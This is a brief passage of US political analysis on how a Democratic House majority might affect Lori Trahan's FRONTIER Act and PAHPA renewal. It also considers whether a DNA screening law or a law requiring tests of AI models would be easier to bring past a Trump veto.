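In the House, Lori Trahan will be in the majority, and her Republican partners on the FRONTIER Act and the PAHPA renewal will lose control of the agenda. She will have more say over both texts, but a bill written mainly by Democrats may attract fewer Republican senators. Trump remains president until January 2029 and can veto whatever Congress passes. Supporters could present a DNA screening law to him as an extension of his own policy, which would be harder to do with a law requiring tests of AI models.
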